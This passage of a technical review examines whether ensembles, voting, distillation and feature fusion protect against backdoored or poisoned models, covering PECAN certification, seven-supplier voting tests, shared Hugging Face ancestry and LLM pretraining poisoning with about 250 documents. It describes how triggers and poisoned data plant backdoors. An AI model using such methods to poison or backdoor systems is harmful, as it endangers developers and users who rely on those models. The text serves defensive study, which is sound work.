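examples. The brackets mean rounding down, and $b$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With votes of 32 to 13, the answer is safe against nine changes. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, since it removes the old version and adds a new one.

Splitting the training data into more parts can make the guarantee cover more changes, but each model then learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 50 models was 70.2% accurate, and at least half of its answers were guaranteed against nine changes to the training data. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee covered only five changes. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from a few examples, so an ensemble of 1,200 models was still 95.9% accurate, and the same guarantee covered 448 changes among 60,000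 training examples.

Using many models also slows classification, though it doesn't have to slow training. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained 16 smaller networks in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network on all the data. The 16 networks took about six to eight times as long as the large one to classify the same pictures.

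The proof assumes that an attacker who changes one training example can completely control the resulting model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many false labels each model can withstand. On CIFAR-10, this method used ten models to guarantee answers against up to 26.5% more false labels than the older method could with 1,000 models. The main results are for idealised, infinitely wide networks and cover only attackers who change labels.

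### PECAN and triggers

Splitting the data limits how many models learn the backdoor, but the attacker also adds a trigger to the input, which might mislead the clean models. Wang and Feizi therefore say the guarantee covers backdoors only if the trigger would fail without any poisoned data.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, removed this assumption by checking each model's response to triggers. Their system works in three steps:

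1. It splits the training data and trains a model on each part.
2. For each input, it tries to prove that no trigger up to a chosen size could change a given model's answer. A model abstains if the proof fails.
3. It counts the proven votes for the winner ($N_1$) and the runner-up ($N_2$), along with the abstentions ($N_3$).

The proof treats every abstaining model as a possible vote for the runner-up. If the attacker adds or removes $r$ training examples, the winner keeps at least $N_1-r$ votes and the runner-up gets at most $N_2+N_3+r$. The answer is therefore safe up to

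$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{N_1-N_2-N_3-b}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

For example, with 70 proven votes for the winner, 10 for the runner-up and 15 abstentions, the answer is safe against 22 changes. If the numerator is negative, PECAN gives no guarantee, which counted as refusing to answer in the attack tests.

Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN against attackers who had poisoned 0.2% of the training pictures or 0.1% of the software samples. An attack succeeded if the trigger turned a right answer into any wrong one.

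| Task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PECAN | Triggered inputs PECAN left unanswered | Accuracy on clean inputs, no defence | Accuracy on clean inputs, PECAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes or birds | 95.5% | 0.9% | 77.3% | 89.7% | 69.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 84.9% | 0.5% | 18.6% | 92.6% | 74.9% |
| Malware detection | 67.2% | 2.2% | 68.4% | 98.4% | 42.4% |

PECAN's attack success rates are low partly because it gives no answer on some inputs. When the researchers made the malware detector answer every time, the attack succeeded 25.5% of the time, while accuracy on clean inputs rose to 89.2%. The trigger check still helped, because splitting the data without it left an attack success rate of 33.9% on the malware task, even though that system also gave no answer on some inputs.

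### Why the guarantees do not cover downloaded models

PECAN's guarantee requires the developer to hold the training data, split it and train every member, so it does not cover someone who downloads five finished models. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that defences of this kind assume poisoned examples make up a small part of the data. A malicious supplier controls the whole training process, so such a limit does little to constrain an attack. Two suppliers may also have trained on the same poisoned web pages, which would let one set of examples influence two votes.

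Splitting the fine-tuning data among ensemble members does not protect against a backdoor in the downloaded model they all start from. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned 500 copies of one small language model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, to choose software tools, each on a different 100 examples. For the median test case, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the ensemble produce a different valid tool call. This guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If the original model had contained a backdoor, all 500 copies would have started with it, and *Malice in Agentland* found that fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors.

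One of Levine and Feizi's own methods has a similar limit. It trains a single feature extractor on all the images, without labels, and builds every member on top of it. With 1,000 members, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.5% to 89.0%. But the guarantee covers only false labels, because an attacker who could alter the images might corrupt the features that all the members share.

A developer could run PECAN's trigger check on downloaded models, since the check needs only their weights. It would work only for triggers up to the chosen size, and PECAN's experiments mostly used simple networks, often trained specially to make the proofs easier. With a more powerful proof method, checking one small photograph on 100 larger networks took 42 minutes.

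The vote-counting argument still applies if the developer counts compromised models instead of poisoned examples. If at most $k$ models are compromised and the trigger does not affect the others, a winning margin of at least $2k+1$ votes means the compromised models did not change the result. To rule out one compromised model's influence, an ensemble of three must be unanimous, while an ensemble of five needs a vote of at least four to one. In the earlier ten-class example, five models would vote four to one for the right answer on 65.6% of triggered inputs. The developer still has to guess $k$, because they cannot tell from the votes how many models an attacker controls.

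## Experiments with voting and with combined features

Few researchers have tested ensembles whose members carry backdoors. In those tests, a hard vote stopped most attacks when each trigger was made for only one member. Feature fusion did worse, because one backdoored network could shift the output even when the others were clean.

### Seven backdoored classifiers in one vote

In *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*, Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025) imagined a customer who gets image classifiers from seven malicious suppliers. Each supplier took a random 40% of the training pictures, added its own trigger to 1% of them, labelled the altered pictures as class 0, and trained the same kind of network on the result. The triggers were plain, chequered or noisy patches, or a faint second picture blended over the whole image.

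The researchers used the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the voting and distillation results, averaged over the seven triggers. The last two rows are for new networks that the researchers trained to imitate the seven original networks.

| System | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, attack success rate | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success rate | CIFAR-10, accuracy on triggered pictures |
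|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained on clean data | 99.4% | 0.0% | 85.3% | 2.9% | 76.7% |
| Each backdoored network alone | 98.4–99.3% | 99.9–100% | 72.9–78.8% | 76.4–99.5% | 0.3–20.3% |
| Soft vote of all seven | 99.5% | 17.2% | 83.9% | 12.0% | 69.6% |
| Hard vote of all seven | 99.5% | 5.6% | 83.1% | 5.1% | 76.9% |
| Intermediate distilled network | 98.9% | 0.1% | 68.6% | 2.6% | 60.3% |
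| Final distilled network | 98.9% | 0.1% | 66.8% | 5.4% | 58.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the hard vote classified triggered photographs as accurately as the clean network did. Part of its 5.1% attack success rate would probably have occurred without any backdoor, since the clean network also put 2.9% of triggered photographs in class 0. Heydari and colleagues describe the votes' drop in clean accuracy as notable, but the clean network had trained on two and a half times as much data as each member. Both votes were at least four percentage points more accurate than the best of the seven networks.

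All seven networks in the ensemble were compromised, but each trigger was made for only one of them. If each trigger had affected only its target, every vote would have been six normally behaving networks against one, and $k$ in the vote-margin condition would have been 1 rather than 7.

The MNIST results suggest that the networks did not always ignore other suppliers' triggers. Each network was right on more than 98% of clean digits, so a single changed vote should almost never have decided the result, yet the attack beat the hard vote 5.6% of the time. The clean network almost never read a triggered digit as a zero, so the triggers did not just look like zeros. A more likely explanation, which Heydari and colleagues also raise, is that a network trained to respond to one supplier's patch sometimes responds to another's. All the suppliers had chosen the same target class, so those extra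 votes went to the same class.

Soft voting did worse on both datasets, probably because a backdoored network tends to be very confident when the input contains its trigger. On MNIST, more than one trigger must have worked against the soft vote at least some of the time. The average success rate over the seven triggers was 17.2%, and a single trigger that always worked would have raised it to only 14.3%.

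### When suppliers choose similar triggers

For CIFAR-10, but not for MNIST, the researchers made three of the seven triggers about 75% alike, to imitate suppliers who choose similar ones. Attack success rates against the hard vote were similar on the two datasets. This does not show that similar triggers are harmless, because the datasets differ in many other ways and the researchers did not test CIFAR-10 with seven dissimilar triggers.

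The three networks with similar triggers probably responded only partly to each other's triggers. If all three had voted for class 0 whenever any of those triggers was present, the attacker would have won about 48% of the votes on those three triggers. That alone would have put the average over all seven at about 20%, but the measured average was 5.1%. The 48% and 20% figures are rough estimates. They assume that ties were broken at random and that the other four networks made independent mistakes and were each right 76% of the time, about the average for these networks on clean photographs.

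Heydari and colleagues did not test models that all respond to exactly the same trigger, and a vote among such models would probably work much less well.

### Distilling several suspicious models into one

Running seven networks for every picture is expensive, so Heydari and colleagues also used distillation to replace them with one network. Their method has three steps:

1. Run all seven suspicious networks on a small set of trusted clean pictures and average their logits.
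2. Train a new network on the same pictures to match both the averaged outputs and the correct labels.
3. Train a smaller network in the same way, with the network from step 2 as its teacher.

In steps 2 and 3, the training loss is

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{label}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{teacher}}$ measures how far the new network's probabilities are from the teacher's, $\ell_{\text{label}}$ measures its error on the correct labels, and $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the balance.

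*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) expects distillation with clean pictures not to transfer a backdoor, because clean pictures do not activate it. But *BeDKD* (2025) warns that ordinary distillation can transfer the backdoor, and in Lin and colleagues' tests on language models, the triggers often still worked after distillation.

On MNIST, distillation cut the attack success rate to about 0.1% and reduced accuracy only slightly. It worked less well on CIFAR-10, where the intermediate network had an attack success rate of 2.6% but a clean accuracy of 68.6%, lower than that of any of the seven backdoored networks. The final network's attack success rate was close to the hard vote's (5.4% compared with 5.1%), but its clean accuracy was 16 percentage points lower. Its main advantage is its smaller size, with 2.8 million parameters compared with about 57 million for the seven networks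 together.

The experiment also does not show how much the suspicious networks contributed. The new networks trained only on clean, correctly labelled pictures, about 4,800 digits or 4,000 photographs, so they might have been free of backdoors without any teacher. The paper does not include a network trained on those pictures alone, which would have shown whether the teachers improved accuracy. Heydari and colleagues suggest that a larger clean set would help on CIFAR-10, but a customer with plenty of trusted data has less need for outside suppliers.

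The clean pictures have to be trustworthy, because an attacker who can tamper with them can plant a backdoor in the new network even if the teacher is clean. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, added altered pictures that contained a trigger and that the clean teacher misclassified as the target class. The new network learned from these mistakes to associate the trigger with that class.

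An earlier method, *BDEKD* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025), applied distillation to a single compromised language model. It made several different copies of the model, cleaned each one and used them together as teachers. This lowered the success rate of six attacks to about 17%, with clean accuracy of around 85%. The method required clean data equal to 20% of the training set. All the teachers came from one model, so it cannot benefit from the independence of different suppliers.

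### One model for each source of data

A developer who collects training data from several contributors can keep a poisoned contribution from affecting more than one member of an ensemble. In *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022) recorded who had supplied each picture and trained one model per contributor, using that contributor's pictures with their labels and everyone else's without. The other models might therefore be trained on pictures containing a malicious contributor's trigger, but not on the false labels attached to them. The researchers then combined the models' outputs with an algorithm for weighing the answers of unreliable experts.

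The researchers tested this with five contributors, one, two or three of them malicious. Each malicious contributor supplied 10% of the training data. The table shows accuracy on pictures containing a trigger, with the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) as the third dataset. For three malicious contributors, it shows the range of accuracies across their triggers.

| Dataset | One network trained on all the data, one attacker | Ensemble, one attacker | Ensemble, three attackers |
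|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.8% | 97.1% | 93.9–95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 93.4% | 92.5–92.6% |
| GTSRB (43 classes) | 0.5% | 97.6% | 96.9–97.0% |

The ensemble still gave the right answer when three of its five contributors were attackers. The attackers had chosen different target classes, so two honest models that agreed could outvote each wrong answer. If all three attackers had chosen the same class, they would have had three of the five votes.

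The attackers were also unusually crude. They put the trigger on every picture they contributed and gave all of those pictures the same false label. A model that learned only from those labels probably gave the same answer to every picture, with or without the trigger. This would explain why the ensemble was almost equally accurate on clean and triggered pictures. A developer could easily spot a model that always gives the same answer.

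On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the ensemble was also more accurate on clean pictures than the single network. Voting may not be the reason, because the ensemble's members used an architecture and training method different from the single network's.

This defence is for people who train their own models. Dawson and colleagues consider it unrealistic that a company would plant backdoors in models it trains for customers, because doing so would irreparably damage its reputation. That argument is weaker for public repositories, where the attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models put up new repositories within days of losing the old ones.

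Splitting the data at random is less useful than splitting it by contributor. *BDEL* (2025), an earlier defence that Heydari and colleagues cite, trains networks with different architectures on random subsets of one dataset. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, each subset will also be about 1% poisoned, which was enough to plant a backdoor in all seven of Heydari and colleagues' networks. *BDEL* therefore also changes how each network trains to make it more resistant, and reports good results against several attacks. It does not need a trusted clean dataset.

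### Accidental errors in the training data

Ensembles cope well with random errors in training data. Chan, Narayanan and colleagues, in *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, trained seven architectures on the same data after mislabelling, repeating or deleting some of it. With 30% of the labels wrong, a majority vote was 79.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.7% for the best single network. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the figures were 91.6% and 89.0%. With no errors in the data, the best single network beat the vote on both datasets. Adding more networks helped less as the ensemble grew.

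One of their examples shows why random errors are easier to outvote than a backdoor. With 30% of the labels wrong, four of the seven networks correctly read a 70 km/h speed limit sign, so the majority was right. With 50% wrong, four networks misread the sign, but each gave a different wrong answer, so the system could detect the disagreement and alert the driver.

If an attacker had poisoned the shared dataset with one trigger, all seven networks could have learned to give the same wrong answer whenever it appeared, and their unanimous vote would have looked reassuring. Different architectures would not necessarily have helped, because every network would have learned from the same poisoned examples.

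Weighting votes by confidence could make an ensemble more vulnerable to backdoors because, as in soft voting, a compromised model that is very confident would have more influence on the result. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) favours this approach but tests it against adversarial examples, not backdoors.

### The lack of larger tests

As of December 2026, these appear to be the largest published tests of voting among backdoored image classifiers. Heydari and colleagues ran theirs on a consumer laptop and lacked the computing power for large datasets, so they chose small ones, with photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Abad and colleagues' review of backdoor defences found that good results on small datasets often did not carry over to harder ones, so the 5.1% for hard voting may not hold for large, modern models.

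Related work in 2026 has mostly combined models in other ways. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) combined language models to suppress a backdoor in one of them, and *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) tested several compromised models whose weights had been merged. *DOBEL* (2025) identifies backdoored ensembles with 98.9% accuracy and notes that researchers have paid little attention to backdoors in ensembles.

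### Three cameras and one steering angle

The main experiment on feature fusion with a backdoored pretrained model is still the self-driving test by Ji and colleagues from 2018. Their system had three cameras, facing left, ahead and right. A separate pretrained network turned each camera's picture into features. The system joined the three sets of features and passed them to a regressor, a small network that output the steering wheel angle as a number.

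The researchers used two well-known image networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, and fine-tuned the whole system on recordings of a human driver. With clean networks, the mean squared error between the system's steering angle and the driver's was 0.018.

In the main test, AlexNet processed the centre camera's picture and two clean VGG-16 networks processed the others. The attacker had altered AlexNet so that it produced the wrong features for one particular centre picture. On scenes with that picture, the squared error was 0.22, about twelve times the normal figure, so the steering angle was off by about three and a half times as much as usual. Fine-tuning beyond about 60 passes through the data made little difference.

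Ji and colleagues then varied the networks and let the attacker prepare for all three pictures of a scene instead of just the centre one:

| Networks (left, centre, right) | Squared error, attacker prepared for the centre picture | Squared error, attacker prepared for all three pictures |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, AlexNet, VGG-16 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, VGG-16, AlexNet | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| AlexNet, AlexNet, AlexNet | 0.26 | 0.67 |

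The last column shows the error with one, two and three altered AlexNets used together. It rose from 0.25 with one to 0.67 with three. The changing mix of architectures may account for some of the increase, but probably not much, since the errors in the middle column are all fairly close to one another.

The attack also worked when the altered networks never received the picture the attacker had prepared for. In the second row, the centre picture went to a clean VGG-16, but the error was 0.18. The researchers suggest that the side cameras' pictures of the same scene were similar enough to activate the backdoor.

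A developer with a clean system for comparison might have noticed the stronger attack, in which the attacker prepared for all three pictures. The attacked system's error on ordinary scenes differed from the clean system's by 0.0074 to 0.0094, or 40% to 50% of the normal error of 0.018.

### Why the clean networks could not overrule the altered one

The steering system never compares three separate answers. If the regressor were a single layer, it would calculate

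$$\text{angle} = w_1\cdot v_1 + w_2\cdot v_2 + w_3\cdot v_3 + b,$$

where $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the features from the three networks, and training sets the weights $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ and the constant $b$. If the attacker shifts $v_2$ by $\delta$, the angle changes by $w_2\cdot\delta$, whatever the other two networks produce. The real regressor had three layers, so this is only an approximation, but Ji and colleagues argue that simple output networks behave in roughly this way.

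Fine-tuning does not correct the problem, because the scenes in the developer's data do not contain the trigger. The altered network produces useful features on these scenes, so the regressor learns to use them as it uses the other networks' features. The data contains no examples in which one network's features are wrong and should be ignored.

A developer could instead build three complete steering networks and use the median of their angles. If one network were compromised, the median would still lie between the angles from the two clean networks. Ji and colleagues did not test this design, which would require each network to steer well from a single camera.

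Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, show that training on clean data may even leave the system heavily dependent on one source. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each supply some information of their own, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and both also supply the same shared information, $z_3$. The correct output is $c_1z_1 + c_2z_2 + c_3z_3$. A fused model can calculate it as

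$$(c_1z_1 + g_1z_3) + (c_2z_2 + g_2z_3), \qquad g_1+g_2=c_3.$$

The first bracket uses the camera's data and the second uses the scanner's. Any split of $c_3$ between $g_1$ and $g_2$ gives perfect answers on clean data, so the training data provides no reason to prefer a balanced split.

If $c_1=c_2=1$ and $c_3=10$, training might produce $g_1=1$ and $g_2=9$. A fault that adds 1 to both of the scanner's values then moves the output by 10, while the same fault in the camera moves it by 2. With an even split, either fault moves the output by 6, so balancing the sources reduces the worst-case error but does not eliminate it.

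Kim and Ghosh therefore trained the model with noise in one source at a time and reduced the largest resulting error. This made a detector for self-driving cars more resistant to noise in a single sensor without reducing its performance on clean data. Training with noise in all the sensors at once does not teach the model to cope when only one is wrong. The method might weaken a backdoor too, but the developer has to generate the noise, and it may be nothing like the shift that the attacker's trigger causes.

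### Evidence in favour of feature fusion

Fusion can still be better than a single source. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) found that detectors combining a camera with a laser scanner resisted adversarial examples aimed at one sensor better than detectors that used only that sensor. The networks were clean, so this is not direct evidence about backdoors. But Ji and colleagues did not test a steering system with a single camera, and the two clean networks in their system may have reduced the attack's effect without preventing it.

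More recent evidence comes from vertical federated learning, in which organisations hold different information about the same people. For example, an insurer might train a classifier on combined features from a health centre and a maker of fitness trackers, each of which runs its own network and keeps its raw data private. A malicious partner has more power here than someone who uploads a model, because it takes part in training and can change its features at any time afterwards.

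Earlier studies reported that such attacks almost always worked. In *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that most of these results did not hold under realistic conditions. The attacks typically assumed that the malicious partner knew some examples of the target class, but the insurer does not have to reveal even what it is predicting. Success rates fell considerably without that knowledge.

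This is a reason to keep the task secret, but it does not mean the other partners' features override the attacker's. Secrecy also protects less against someone who publishes a model for a known purpose, such as the face-recognition model in Ji and colleagues' earlier test.

Feature fusion also makes it harder to respond to a suspected backdoor. Zhao and colleagues point out that the classifier needs features from every partner, so removing one usually means rebuilding the whole system. In a voting ensemble, the developer can drop a suspicious model and count the remaining votes without retraining.

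## Models that share an origin

Voting blocks a backdoored model's answer only if the other models do not vote for the same answer. Several models may share a backdoor because they were derived from the same backdoored base model or trained on the same poisoned web pages. A clean model may also vote for the attacker's answer if the trigger resembles a feature it learned from clean data.

### The odds of a second compromised member

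Take a vote among three models, one of them compromised. Suppose each of the other two carries the same backdoor with probability $q$, independently of the other, and that the trigger always works. One more compromised member gives the attacker a majority, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-q)^2.$$

In a vote among five, the attacker needs two of the other four members.

| Chance that each other member has the same backdoor ($q$) | Attacker has a majority of three | Attacker has a majority of five |
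|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 19% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 75% | 69% |

This calculation treats each member as a separate risk, which is wrong if they all come from one base model. Suppose 1% of base models have a backdoor and fine-tuning never removes it. If three members come from three different base models, at least two are compromised in about 0.03% of cases, even if every backdoor uses the same trigger and target class. If all three come from the same base model, the figure is 1%, about 34 times as high. With five members, the risk of a compromised majority falls to 0.001% if each comes from a different base model, but stays at 1% if they all come from the same one.

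Fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor, which lowers the risk but does not make the members independent. If each copy of a backdoored base model has a 50% chance of keeping the backdoor, there is a 50% chance that at least two of three copies will have it. The copies may tend to keep or lose it together if developers fine-tune them in similar ways.

### Different publishers, one ancestor

Models from three publishers can easily have a common ancestor. Alibaba publishes the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an account called bartowski publishes a compressed version of it, and Nvidia built Eagle2.5-8B partly from the original. This example comes from *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which maps the ancestry of models on Hugging Face as of 3 February 2026.

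The final map contains 685,139 models, of which 61,386 are base models. Most models have few or no descendants, but a small minority have many. The largest connected group contains 43.7% of the models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B. These three do not share an ancestor, but they are in the same group because some developers have merged models from different families. The 43.7% figure is therefore not the chance that two models are related.

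According to a Hugging Face report from August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, the site hosted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 derived from Google's models. The third-largest source was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune copies of models, many of them based on Qwen. However, Qwen is a family of many base models, and a backdoor in the weights of one would not automatically be in the others.

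Unrelated models can also reach a developer through the same distributor. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025. A developer might choose three models with different ancestors and download them all from one of these organisations. Anyone who controlled that organisation's account could put the same backdoor in all three.

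The recorded family trees are also incomplete. Wei and colleagues found usable ancestry information for only 29% of the 2,556,240 models they started with. Laufer and colleagues counted only the relationships that uploaders had declared, and warn that many other models may be related. They found that documentation gets shorter with each generation, and that a fine-tuned model's description is about half as long as its parent's. Some of the family trees they mapped are nearly 40 generations deep.

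### One set of poisoned pages, several models

Developers who train their own base models can still end up with the same backdoor if they collect the same poisoned text from the web. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions found that an attacker needs surprisingly little of this text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including every size, trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger ones had much more clean text to dilute the poison. The other half were smaller models that trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

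Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model output gibberish whenever the prompt contained the trigger. It worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

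Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Two suppliers who fine-tune unrelated base models on the same poisoned public dataset could therefore both produce compromised models.

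For an ensemble, this means that the same pages could compromise several members at once. Suppose an attacker publishes $N$ poisoned pages, and a developer's collection and filtering keep a share $f$ of them. If 250 pages are enough, the attack works on every developer for whom

$$fN \ge 250.$$

An attack with 5,000 poisoned pages would work on any developer who kept at least 5% of them, even if the developers' datasets differed in content and size. Adding another web-trained model to the ensemble would help only if its developer had filtered out nearly all of the poisoned pages.

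The threshold of 250 comes from tests of a simple backdoor in fairly small models, and a more complicated behaviour might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survived the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a trigger that made the model switch to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found backdoors that survived the later stages of training, but with 0.1% of the data poisoned.

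Outsiders usually cannot tell how much two models' training data overlap. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022, but 39% by 2025.

### When clean models respond to the trigger

An attacker can pick a trigger that already causes errors in clean models, like the yellow square in Gu and colleagues' tests, or exploit a shortcut that clean models have learned on their own, like TrojAI's "natural" trojans. A vote is most at risk when the clean models' errors tend to be in favor of the target class.

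Suppose each clean model is right on 90% of triggered pictures, and 60% of its mistakes are votes for the attacker's target class. It then votes for the target class on 6% of triggered pictures. The table shows how often the attacker would get a majority with one compromised member.

| Members | Clean models err independently | Clean models always make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.6% | 6% |
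| 5 | 2.0% | 6% |

Going from three members to five cuts the attacker's success rate by more than 80% if the clean models err independently, but doesn't change it if they always make the same mistakes. In the three-member vote, shared mistakes lower the attacker's success rate, because the attack needs only one of the two clean models to err, and that is more likely when they err independently.

### Programs written by separate teams

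Software engineers had a similar debate in the 1980s about N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote decides between the outputs. The method relies on independently developed programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, using 27 versions of one program written from the same specification at two universities. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software.

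The assumption of independence was false for this program. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a later study of the same versions, describes them as extremely reliable individually, but two or more of them failed on the same input far more often than expected. Programmers can make the same mistake without copying from each other, since they may all overlook the same awkward case in the specification.

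Some proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it had done and found. The experiment covered only one program, and it did not show that voting is useless. A vote can still correct many errors when failures are somewhat correlated, but a developer who multiplies the individual failure rates will overestimate the vote's reliability.

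Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the acceptable failure rate in life-critical systems is so low that experiments cannot establish whether versions fail independently. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) reported in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that fault correlation was still debated almost twenty years after the original experiment. Backdoors are even harder to test for, because a developer could run millions of ordinary inputs without including the trigger once.

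### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, which had more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed.

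This limits what a vote can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine models and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single model 71.8%.

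Voting did better in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data. The panel beat every individual member, although by the same formula it had about 2.6 effective votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for one already on the panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, a vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

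Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, so no vote among them could have given the right answer to those. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs had predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1%.

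These experiments measured ordinary mistakes, and the benefit of choosing unrelated models could be larger for backdoors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows why. If two models fail with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their failures have correlation $\rho$, both fail with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

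Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read from a model's activations whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Errors were common in these tests, so the first term of the formula accounted for about half of the joint failures.

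For rare failures, the second term dominates. If two models each have a 1% chance of carrying a given backdoor, the chance that both carry it is 0.01% if the risks are independent. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 0.31%, about 31 times as much. A shared base model could therefore matter far more for backdoors than the small differences in these tests suggest.

### Choosing members that differ

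In multi-version machine learning, researchers try to make models fail differently. Slides by the System Dependability Lab (2025), a research group in Japan, compare this with N-version programming, in which programs differ because separate teams write them using different languages and tools. Machine-learning models differ in their algorithms, training settings and input data. This variety can help with ordinary errors, but three models with different settings could still start from the same backdoored weights.

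Machida (2019) points out in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* that a diverse system can compensate for a component that fails, whether from a defect or a malicious attack. But the gain is hard to predict. Machida notes in *Using Diversities to Model the Reliability of N-version Machine Learning System* that developers do not know all the inputs on which each model fails, or how often those inputs will occur in use.

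Developers can estimate diversity from the models' outputs instead. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) asked 38 language models the same 100 open-ended questions. They measured how well one model's answers compressed together with another's, since compressing two texts together saves more space when they share more structure. After correcting for the answers' length and the characters they contained, they chose groups of five models that differed most on this measure. In majority votes on separate benchmarks, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

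This is a modest improvement, and the method needs neither the models' weights nor correct answers to the questions. But it would not detect a dormant backdoor, because two fine-tuned models could write very differently and still respond to the same trigger.

### What a developer can verify

One attack is less likely to reach several members of an ensemble if they differ in base model, training data and supplier. Different architectures also help, mainly because they are evidence that the models do not share weights.

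| What should differ | What a developer can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Declared ancestry, and similarities in weights or answers | Undeclared ancestors |
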